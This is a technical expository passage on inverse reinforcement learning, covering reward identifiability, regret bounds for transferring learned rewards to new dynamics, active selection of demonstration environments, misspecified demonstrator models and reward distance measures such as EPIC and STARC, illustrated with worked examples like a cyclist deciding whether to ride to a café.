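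Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the data also determine how agents would respond to a new action that is a random mixture of existing ones, with payoffs equal to their weighted average. Their simulation of firms entering and leaving a market shows how predictions about percentage changes in payoffs go wrong. The data can't separate a firm's entry cost, its running costs and the scrap value it recovers on leaving, so analysts often set one of them to zero. If running costs are positive but analysts set them to zero, they overestimate both the entry cost and the scrap value. The model still fits the firms' past behaviour, but when analysts simulate a subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost, firms appear to profit from entering and leaving repeatedly, and the model overstates turnover. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the model can get the direction of the subsidy's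 effect wrong. These errors in predicted behaviour would not occur with a subsidy of a known amount.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the data can be enough to predict how agents will respond to a policy but not how much it will change their welfare.

The remainder formula shows one way that correct assumptions about payoffs can let analysts predict how a firm would respond to more volatile prices. Suppose the firm's state consists of whether it is in the market and the current price, which it can't influence. Suppose also that the analysts' assumptions allow only potentials that depend only on whether the firm is in the market. If prices become more volatile, each action still leads to the same expected potential, so the remainder is zero. Every reward that fits the old data and the assumptions therefore predicts the same response.

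## Bounds on the loss after transfer

Recordings give only estimates of the demonstrator's action probabilities, so a learned reward is usually slightly wrong even for the source environment. Researchers have therefore recently tried to bound how much true reward a robot can lose in the target environment because of these errors.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward r̂ ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if

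regret(r̂, T') ≤ ε for every T' in the set

The demonstrators share one reward but act under different transition laws. The learner looks for a reward under which every demonstrator's value is within ε̂ of the best possible. Let ε be the regret after transfer, computed from values that include the entropy bonus, with ε = 0 for exact transfer. The learner can estimate ε̂ from source data but cannot observe ε, so the aim is to bound ε in terms of ε̂.

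### Two environments that reveal almost the same thing

With demonstrations from two environments, the error in the learned reward has to lie in both subspaces U_P, which contain the shaping that each environment leaves open. Cao and colleagues, and later Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this settles the reward up to a constant. It does so exactly when the two subspaces share nothing but the constant rewards. In terms of the matrices E and P from the previous section, the condition is

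rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition is not enough when the action probabilities are estimated. Their first environment is the two-state one described earlier, where every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, and a reward of −1 in state 1 fits as well as the true reward of 1. In their second environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.25, except action 0 in state 0, which does so with probability 0.25 + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

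Suppose β is 0.01, with γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1. The demonstrator prefers state 1, so in state 0 of the second environment she takes action 0 about 49.8% of the time. Under the reward with the wrong sign, she would take it about 50.2% of the time. No other choice in either environment distinguishes the two rewards. An observer would need about 50,000 recorded choices in state 0 for the gap between these predictions to reach two standard errors. Measured by the wrong reward, her behaviour is only about 0.0001 short of optimal.

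The wrong reward causes a much larger loss in a third environment, where an agent in state 0 can stay or move to state 1, and an agent in state 1 remains there. Moving is clearly better under the true reward, but an agent with the wrong reward has about a 96% chance of staying in state 0 at each step. It loses 9.63 if it starts in state 0 and nothing if it starts in state 1, an average of about 4.81, which matches the figure Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. The transition law printed in their paper differs slightly from the one described here and gives a loss of only about 1.1, so it probably contains a typo.

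The second source environment leaves nearly the same errors undetected as the first, even though the chance of reaching state 0 drops from 75% to about 25%. The drop is nearly the same for every action in every state, so it changes the expected potential by nearly the same amount everywhere. The remainder is almost a constant, which does not affect behaviour.

### Measuring the difference with angles

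The rank condition gives only a yes-or-no answer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which measure how differently the two subspaces are oriented. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. A standard matrix computation, the singular value decomposition, gives all the angles at once.

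The first angle between any two transition laws is zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, measures how close the subspaces are to also sharing a harmful direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees when β is 0.01 and about 36 degrees when β is 0.75, its largest possible value.

Their first theorem covers learning in two environments. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all transition laws, with

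ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

The proof has three steps:

1. A demonstrator can be within ε̂ of optimal for r̂ only if the reward error lies within a distance √(2ε̂/σ) of her environment's subspace. The constant σ is small if large changes in the reward barely affect how good her behaviour looks.
2. The error must be this close to both subspaces. In the simplest case, picture two lines that cross at an angle θ₂, each with a strip of that half-width around it. The farthest point that lies in both strips is √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) from the crossing, so this is the largest possible error, apart from a constant.
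3. In any target environment, the loss is at most the squared error divided by 2η. The constant η is small if small errors in the reward can cost a lot.

Substituting the second step into the third gives the formula. In the two-state example, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 98,000 at β = 0.01 and about 11 at β = 0.75. With more than two demonstrators, the same bound holds for the pair of environments with the largest θ₂, but it may be loose.

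The second theorem covers a single demonstrator and a target law near the source law. It uses the largest principal angle between the two laws, θ_max, and the largest distance D between any two rewards the learner considers:

ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}

More data can reduce the first term in the brackets but not the second, which depends only on how much the target differs from the source. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples with tiny changes in dynamics do not contradict this theorem, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward and let it depend only on the state and action.

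θ_max is always small if the two laws are close, but it can also be small when they are not. In the two-state example with β = 0 it is exactly zero, so any reward that fits one environment transfers perfectly to the other.

The loss in this theorem grows with the square of the angle, while the earlier bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) grows in proportion to the remainder. The difference comes from the entropy bonus, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward, so small errors in the policy cause very little loss. Without the bonus, a small reward error still implies a small loss, but near-optimal demonstrations no longer imply a small reward error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to get without restricting the reward in some other way.

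### How large the constants are

For the usual soft-optimal demonstrator, whose bonus is Shannon entropy, the two-environment bound becomes

ε = ε̂ × 2H²D|S||A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/α) / [ν²α sin²(θ₂/2)]

Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, R is the largest reward in absolute value, α is the entropy weight, and ν is the smallest discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. The theorems require ν to be above zero, which random starting states can ensure. The loss in them is per step, equal to (1 − γ) times the discounted total, so the 4.81 above corresponds to 0.481.

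These constants are enormous. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and θ₂ at 36 degrees, ε is about 10¹⁹ times ε̂. The horizon appears in two exponents, so the bound gets much worse as the demonstrator becomes more patient. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases just one factor, exp(2RH/α), from about 5 × 10⁸ to about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

The exponential factor comes from actions that the demonstrator almost never takes. The proof uses a lower bound on her action probabilities, which shrinks exponentially with the horizon because a mistake can lose more reward when its consequences last longer. If she takes an action once in a trillion choices, the recordings contain almost no evidence about whether it is bad or disastrous. Such actions also become rarer as α falls and her behaviour becomes more deterministic.

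Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse a Tsallis entropy bonus, under which bad actions stay more likely. The constant then grows only as a power of the horizon, and is about 2 × 10¹³ in the two-state example. But a designer can't switch to Tsallis entropy just to get a better bound, because the choice of bonus is an assumption about how the demonstrator behaves.

The single-demonstrator theorem avoids the exponential factor if the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, since ε̂ is then zero. Even then, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 per step in the two-state example requires θ_max to be under about 0.07 degrees.

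All of these bounds are worst-case guarantees, and nobody has shown that losses can get this large. In the example with β = 0.01, the loss in the third environment was about 40,000 times the demonstrator's shortfall, which is large but far below the theoretical factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether the constants can be improved.

### How many demonstrations it takes

To connect the bounds to data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse an algorithm that learns from several demonstrators at once. In each round, it finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward in each source environment. It then raises the reward for an action in a given state if the demonstrator takes that action there more often than the policy does.

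With K environments, the number of demonstrations the algorithm needs from each grows in proportion to K/ε̂², so halving ε̂ requires four times as many. For a problem with two states and two actions, the explicit formula gives about 16 million demonstrations from each of two environments to reach ε̂ = 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the demonstrators are not quite optimal for the shared reward, their shortfall adds a further error that more data cannot remove.

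An experiment tested the theory in a windy gridworld with 36 squares and four moves. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one extra square in the wind's direction. One demonstrator acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The true reward was +1 or −1 on ten randomly chosen state-action pairs, and the number of demonstrations from each environment ranged from 1,000 to a million.

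As the wind strengthened, the angle θ₂ grew and the learned reward came closer to the true one. In light wind, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting reward, as one would expect when the data barely constrain some directions. Rewards learned in strong wind also transferred better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer to a full-strength south wind and to a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a new direction, so that "right" meant down and "up" meant right. The angle mattered more in the second test. Even in this small grid, good transfer took a very large number of demonstrations.

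*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features in a single environment. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, if each error counts according to how much it affects behaviour. Earlier guarantees, which concerned how well the learned reward explains the demonstrations, shrank only as 1/√n. The paper also proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can beat the 1/n rate for the weights when transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the assumed model.

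### Choosing where to demonstrate

If demonstrations reveal different things about the reward in different environments, choosing where the expert demonstrates can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. This is useful when environments are easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics lab, for example, can change the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator for every recording. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick one environment from a fixed list each round and request a few demonstrations in it.

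The comparison between environments uses the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward weights. The slope with respect to each weight is the expected total of the corresponding feature under the best policy, so the curvature measures how quickly behaviour responds to a change in the weights. In a single choice between two actions with an entropy weight of 1, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. The curvature is 0.21 for a demonstrator who picks the first action 70% of the time and 0.0099 for one who picks it 99% of the time. An observer therefore needs about 21 times as many choices from the second demonstrator to estimate her reward gap equally well.

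Directions with zero curvature, such as shaping, make up the environment's unidentified component.

The learner adds up the curvature from all demonstrations so far. For each environment on the list, it then finds the direction in which behaviour there depends most on the reward, relative to the information already collected about that direction. Villin and colleagues call this ratio the information gain and prove that it bounds the regret. The environment with the largest bound is therefore where a new demonstration would help most, so the learner requests the next one there.

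The curvature depends on the unknown reward, so the learner needs a rough estimate before it can choose well. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up phase in which it takes the environments in turn. After that, the largest regret over the list shrinks roughly in proportion to

d⋆ d_U / (number of demonstrations)

where d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the environments on the list can reveal, and d⋆ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information in them. The length of the list does not appear in this rate. If the learner keeps taking turns, the guarantee has the length of the list in place of d_U, because most demonstrations may come from environments with nothing new to show.

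However, the guarantee can require a long warm-up. The required length grows as the curvature in the least-known direction shrinks, and that curvature is tiny if it depends on actions the demonstrator rarely takes. The learner also cannot compute this length, because it depends on the true reward.

Villin and colleagues split the regret bound for a target environment outside the list into two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations, at the same rate as before. The second is a bias that depends on how large the weights may be and on how sensitive behaviour in the target is to reward directions that no environment on the list reveals. For example, if no source environment lets the agent reach icy ground, no number of demonstrations will show how much the demonstrator dislikes ice, and a robot in an icy target may behave badly. Only adding a suitable environment to the list can remove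 this bias.

The method was tested on random problems with 20 states and five actions, using lists of ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments that were not on the list. In a "uniformly diverse" list, every pair of environments differs by a similar amount. In an "arbitrarily diverse" list, some environments are nearly redundant and others are isolated.

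| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one fixed environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
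| RIME (imitation designed for robustness to changed dynamics) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are more useful than others. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, it cut the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. It mostly chose the most isolated environment and those whose rewards transferred best on average. On the uniformly diverse lists, its choices were close to taking turns, and it cut the loss by about 9%. Skipping the warm-up worked slightly better on both kinds of list, although the guarantee requires the warm-up.

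With only one source environment, IRL did worse than behaviour cloning on both kinds of list. In the worst case, retraining on a reward that contained a lot of unidentified shaping did more harm than copying the demonstrator's old policy.

A second experiment used 100 random mazes of 49 squares with three goals of different value. Regret was measured over these mazes. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same regret after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Such mazes can still be informative, because a demonstrator who can't reach any goal in an open layout wanders at random, which shows that she values all the ordinary squares equally.

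The environment-design row in the table is for an earlier method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024). The method requests demonstrations where it predicts the current reward estimate will perform worst. It has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations, and it must solve many more planning problems before each request, whereas active choice reuses policies that IRL has already computed.

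Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. Their algorithm first picks environments that together expose every constraint the training set can place on the reward. It then picks demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops that supply those constraints. In new grid layouts, the learned rewards had zero or nearly zero regret, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread at random led to a clear loss. On average, demonstrations from about five environments were enough. A learner without such a teacher has to discover which environments are informative while it learns.

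### Estimating the reward and the plan together

The bounds so far assume that the robot can plan perfectly in the target environment. Often it has only recorded transitions from that environment, so errors in its estimate of the target dynamics add to errors in the reward. Hao and colleagues study how these errors combine, but their results leave out the loss caused by a wrong anchor reward.

The obvious method works in sequence, estimating the reward from source data and then planning with it as if it were exact. Hao and colleagues show that three errors then affect the target values at first order, meaning roughly in proportion to their size:

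- errors in the estimated source transitions,
- errors in the estimated target transitions,
- the source residual, which is the amount by which the fitted source values fail to satisfy their own equation.

Solving the source and target equations as one problem removes the direct effect of the residual. For example, suppose the source equation is x = 1 + 0.9x, whose solution is 10, but the fitting procedure stops at 9. The sequential method plans with 9, although the error can be calculated from the residual. The residual is 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0.1, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, which is exactly the missing amount. The joint method applies this kind of correction automatically.

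It can't correct errors in the transitions. If sampling error changes the 0.9 to 0.89, the equation is wrong, and solving it exactly gives 9.09. The joint method isn't guaranteed to do better on every dataset either, because it fits a larger problem and has its own sampling error.

For both methods, Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in the target values by terms that shrink as one over the square root of the number of source and target transitions. Their regret bound is proportional to the square root of this error bound, so halving the regret bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments. For the joint method, the bound also gets worse if the source data rarely cover the states and actions that the best target policy needs.

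They compared the methods in the sepsis simulator, which has 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients' conditions evolve, the discount factor, and the entropy weight. They used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, each 20 steps long, to represent a setting where expert demonstrations are scarce.

| Entropy weight in the target | Squared value error, sequential | Squared value error, joint | Regret, sequential | Regret, joint |
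| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.739 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.327 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.872 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

At the lowest entropy weight, the joint method cut the value error by 92% but the regret by less than 2%. Hao and colleagues traced almost all of the sequential method's error to its estimates of how good its chosen treatments were, and very little to differences between its policy and the best one. An error that raises the value of every treatment in a state by the same amount counts fully towards the value error but adds nothing to the regret, because it doesn't change which treatment looks best.

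## Inferring a reward with a wrong model of the dynamics

Transfer concerns changes in the dynamics after learning, but a learner can also be wrong about the dynamics during learning. It may assume one transition law, T₁, while the demonstrator chooses her actions based on another, T₂, because the learner or the demonstrator has misjudged the environment. The learned reward is then wrong even before transfer.

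Suppose that on her day off the cyclist can stay at home, which is worth 0, or ride to a café along a path that may be icy. Reaching the café is worth 6 and a fall is worth −10. Only 5% of rides end in a fall, but she believes 50% do. She therefore values the ride at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. If she is soft-optimal with an entropy weight of 1, she rides on about 12% of her days off.

An observer knows the true 5%, knows what a fall costs her, and assumes that she knows the risk too. To explain the 12%, he needs a café reward x with

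0.95x − 0.05 × 10 = −2

which gives x ≈ −1.58. He concludes that she dislikes the café. A robot that plans with this reward stays at home, although riding is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.5 = 5.2 under her true reward. Its regret is 5.2 in the same environment where he watched her.

The observer reaches the same conclusion if she is right that the risk is 50% and he wrongly assumes 5%. She appears to dislike the café whenever he assumes a risk below 20%. At the true risk of 50%, staying at home is the correct choice, so his mistake does no damage until someone grits the path. After that the robot still stays at home, with a regret of 6.

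### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition of a tolerable mistake. Let f be the learner's model of behaviour, a function that turns each reward into a policy, and let g be the function that actually produces the demonstrations. If the true reward is R, the learner sees the policy g(R) and returns some reward R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R). The definition also needs a criterion for treating two rewards as equivalent, such as having the same optimal policies in a given environment. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if:

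- R̂ and R are equivalent whenever f(R̂) = g(R);
- f can produce every policy that g produces, so the learner never meets data that its model rules out;
- any two rewards that f maps to the same policy are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct;
- f and g are different functions.

The third condition excludes lucky accidents, in which f confuses two very different rewards but g happens never to produce the policy they share.

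Some mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. An observer who assumes β = 2 for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose β is 1 infers a reward half as large as the true one, which ranks all policies the same way. A wrong entropy weight for a soft-optimal demonstrator is harmless for the same reason. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learned reward must rank every policy correctly, no other mistakes are harmless under these two models. No mistake is harmless under the model of an exactly optimal demonstrator.

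Their Theorem 62 concerns mistakes about the transition law. It covers every model of behaviour that is unaffected by S'-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's outcomes without changing the average. Such a model is not robust if the learner applies it with transition law T₁ while the demonstrator acts on T₂, however slightly the two differ. This holds for any transition law T₃ used to compare optimal policies.

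The proof starts from the fact that T₃ cannot equal both T₁ and T₂, and then applies the transfer theorem (Theorem 52) to whichever law it differs from:

- If T₃ differs from T₁, take any reward that the learner might return. Redistributing it under T₁ gives other rewards that fit the data equally well, and some of them have different optimal policies under T₃.
- If T₃ differs from T₂, redistribute the true reward under T₂. The result would have produced the same demonstrations but can have different optimal policies under T₃. Whatever the learner returns is wrong for one of the two.

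The café shows how a tiny mistake can do this. Suppose the risk really is 50%, the cyclist knows it, and the observer assumes 49%. If he knows that a fall is worth −10, he infers a café reward of 5.69 instead of 6, which is a small error. But if he has to infer the reward y for a fall as well, he has one equation for two unknowns:

0.51x + 0.49y = −2

One solution is x = −200 and y ≈ 204. These rewards average about +2 on the real path, so the robot rides out, even though the ride is worth −2 to her.

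When the reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution has nothing to move, and the damage takes a form familiar from transfer. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the learner computes the reward from her policy and some value function v by the formula of Cao and colleagues, but with T₁ in place of T₂. If T₂ is also the real law, a robot in the source environment therefore optimises the true reward plus harmless shaping and an error of

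γ Σ [T₂(s'|s,a) − T₁(s'|s,a)] v(s')

This is the earlier remainder with −v as the potential, so the same regret bound applies. As before, the demonstrations do not limit v.

### Distances between rewards

Theorem 62 concerns whether optimal policies match exactly, so even a negligible loss counts as a failure. Measuring the size of a failure requires a distance between rewards, but subtracting one reward from the other does not give a useful distance. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward and a large positive multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close but rank policies in opposite orders. Better distances first remove differences that do not affect how the rewards rank policies.

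Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed one called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It replaces each reward with

r(s,a,s') + E[γr(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γr(S,A,S')]

where S, S' and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any shaping term cancels in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over random transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which removes positive scaling and runs from 0 to 1.

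Many of those random transitions are impossible in the real environment, and a learned reward can be unreliable on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduces DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which uses an approximate model of the dynamics to keep the comparison close to transitions that can occur.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) also removes S'-redistribution, for example by replacing both rewards with their advantage functions under the same fixed policy. It then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between them. Theorem 53 uses Skalse and Abate's version of this distance, which is 0 when the two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order.

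| Distance | Differences it ignores | Does it use the transition law? | Regret bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | Shaping, positive scaling | No | Upper bound that grows with the size of the reward |
| DARD | Shaping, positive scaling | Yes, an approximate model | Neither of the two bounds that STARC has |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling, S'-redistribution | Yes | Upper and lower bounds relative to what is at stake |

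To state STARC's upper bound, let J₁(π) be the expected discounted total of reward R₁ under policy π. If a second reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that does not depend on the rewards or policies. Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the learned one, and π₁ and π₂ their optimal policies. The left side is then the regret in the environment whose transition law STARC used. The lower bound has the same form, with a smaller constant, and holds for at least one pair of policies. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

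EPIC's bound limits the loss from optimising one reward in place of another, under any dynamics. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance and to the size of the true reward, and it is weaker if the optimal policies spend their time on transitions that the random draws rarely include. The size of a reward is a poor measure of how much value a bad policy can lose, because S'-redistribution can make a reward very large without changing the value of any policy.

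Skalse and Abate reject EPIC for their analysis because S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. Every standard model of behaviour predicts the same behaviour for such rewards, so every result about them would be vacuous. For transfer, though, this sensitivity is an advantage, because such rewards can lead to different behaviour under new dynamics, and a STARC distance computed in the source environment does not reflect that difference. A designer who knows the target's transition law can compute the STARC distance in the target environment instead.

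### How large the errors can be

When robustness is defined by a distance between rewards instead of an equivalence criterion, a model is ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 73) that if the learner's transition law is wrong in any way, none of the standard models is ε-robust under the STARC distance for any ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees and a right angle gives a distance of 0.71.

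The proof reuses the two cases of Theorem 62. If T₃ differs from T₂, two possible true rewards can produce identical demonstrations but have a distance of almost 1 under T₃, so any reward the learner returns must be about 0.5 or more from one of them. If T₃ differs from T₁, two rewards that the learner might return are almost 1 apart.

Theorem 74 gives the same result for a wrong discount factor, provided that actions affect where the agent goes. Using a wrong discount factor is a common mistake, since published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

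These theorems apply to every true reward. Some other reward always produces the same demonstrations but is far from the true reward in the wrong environment. Restricting only the true reward therefore does not help, but restricting both it and the rewards that the learner may return can help.

Theorem 71 covers small errors in the policy, whatever their cause. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is always within δ of the one the learner's model predicts. The learned reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. Theorem 72 shows that under STARC no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, has this property for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1.

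The proof uses two rewards, made by multiplying any reward that ranks some policies above others by c and by −c. These rewards have a STARC distance of 1, but as c shrinks toward zero, the demonstrator's policies under them approach the same policy. For example, a soft-optimal demonstrator who values one route 0.02 above another takes it 50.5% of the time, and one who values it 0.02 below takes it 49.5%, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference.

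This result is less alarming than the one on transition laws, because a robot that picks the wrong route loses only 0.02 in the demonstrator's own units. The STARC distance is still the largest possible because STARC divides by how much the choice of route matters. Skalse and Abate show that requiring a minimum size for the reward does not restore the guarantee, since a reward can contain a large constant while the part that affects behaviour is tiny. A minimum size for the standardised reward would exclude these cases. Adding a maximum size would ensure that small enough policy errors produce only small reward errors in the source environment.

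They also show that the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models tolerate a mistake up to ε exactly when the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of her true one. An ε of 0.1 allows the standardised reward to change by about 20%. In the café example, the cyclist acts as if her reward for the café were −1.58. She has only one choice to make, so the STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if the same option is better under both and 1 if different options are. Here the better option differs, so the observer's error is the largest possible.

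### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their set-up, the reward has a known form with unknown parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the learned and true θ, and the error in the learner's model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another.

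Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any model, any dataset and any positive divergence, however small, some demonstrator within that divergence of the model produces a parameter error greater than half the largest possible value. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. In one example, she becomes a billion times more likely to choose from a narrow band around the single recorded action, but only when θ is close to 0. If the band is narrow enough, her policy hardly differs from the model's, but the θ inferred from the data is wrong. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because real biases aren't tailored to a particular dataset.

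Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, as θ rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true policy and the model at the states she visits. If she is soft-optimal under a mistaken belief about the dynamics, a second bound limits that divergence, and together they give

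expected squared error ≤ 4|A| R_max Δ / [c(1 − γ)²]

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed next-state probabilities for any state and action.

In contrast to Theorem 73, the bound falls to zero as the learner's transition law approaches the demonstrator's, but its constants can still make it uninformative. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a squared error of 32/c if one percentage point of probability moves between two outcomes (Δ = 0.02). In a single yes-or-no choice, c is proportional to the smallest value of the curvature p(1 − p) from the previous section, so the bound is weakest for demonstrators who almost always make the same choice.

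The assumption can fail even in simple problems, and Hong and colleagues give a navigation example where it does. They tested how errors behave in practice with several kinds of bias:

- **Gridworlds.** The demonstrator chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava to avoid. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but she believed that they did so less often. In other runs she discounted the future too heavily.
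- **Simulated Lunar Lander.** The unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The demonstrator misjudged how much the engines accelerate the craft, or had not finished learning to fly it.
- **Human pilots.** Ten people flew the lander. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and used mixtures of it and a near-optimal policy as the learner's model.

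In all of these tests, the reward error shrank as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrator's policy, and small divergences never produced large errors. The divergence between policies predicted the reward error better than the error in the dynamics model did, because the same false belief changed behaviour much more in some gridworlds than in others.

However, each experiment had only one unknown number. This is like the café problem when the penalty for a fall is known, where a one-point mistake about the ice changed the inferred reward only from 6 to 5.69. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the demonstrations best, which rules out the redistribution and shaping behind Theorems 62 and 73. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has established when strong concavity should hold. They also reject distance between parameters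 as a measure, since rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite ways.

So the two sets of results are compatible. A roughly correct transition law gives a roughly correct reward if the learner already knows the reward's form and the demonstrations determine its parameters. There is no such guarantee if the reward can be any function of transitions. Even in the first case, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters rather than the regret after transfer. Some target environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the target.

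### Estimating beliefs along with the reward

One can estimate the demonstrator's beliefs instead of assuming them, but different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same choices. The cyclist's 12% fits a believed risk of 50% and a café reward of 6, but it also fits 20% and 0, or 5% and −1.58. More generally, the result of Cao and colleagues on soft-optimal policies implies that for any transition law she might believe in, some state-action reward makes her observed policy soft-optimal. Her choices alone therefore cannot rule out any belief.

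In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that when a learner infers both the reward and the model of behaviour from one source of data, preferring simple combinations of the two doesn't rule out degenerate answers. One such answer is that the demonstrator is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she did. Methods that estimate beliefs therefore need further information, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

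Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, fit the reward and the transition law together, so that both the demonstrator's choices and the recorded states that followed them are likely. This helps when recordings are scarce. A cyclist who avoids an icy path leaves few records of what happens on it, but if she knows the risk, her avoidance is evidence of ice. The inference requires her beliefs to match the real dynamics, or to be related to them in a known way. If she wrongly believes the path is icy, the method has to reconcile her choices with outcomes that contradict that belief.

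Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) allow for false beliefs about the dynamics in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They first watch people perform tasks with known rewards and find the transition law under which their actions look nearly optimal. They then keep that law fixed while inferring the reward in a new task. In the café example, an observer who already knows that the café is worth 6 to her can solve 6(1 − q) − 10q = −2 to find that she believes the risk q is 50%. He can then correctly infer how much she values a different destination along the same path. The method assumes that people carry the same beliefs from task to task and don't revise them with experience. It also needs either enough tasks with known rewards to reveal their beliefs about every transition that matters, or a model of those beliefs with few parameters.

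The problem is much harder when the rewards are unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a demonstrator whose irrationality is known to the observer can reveal more about her reward than an optimal demonstrator.

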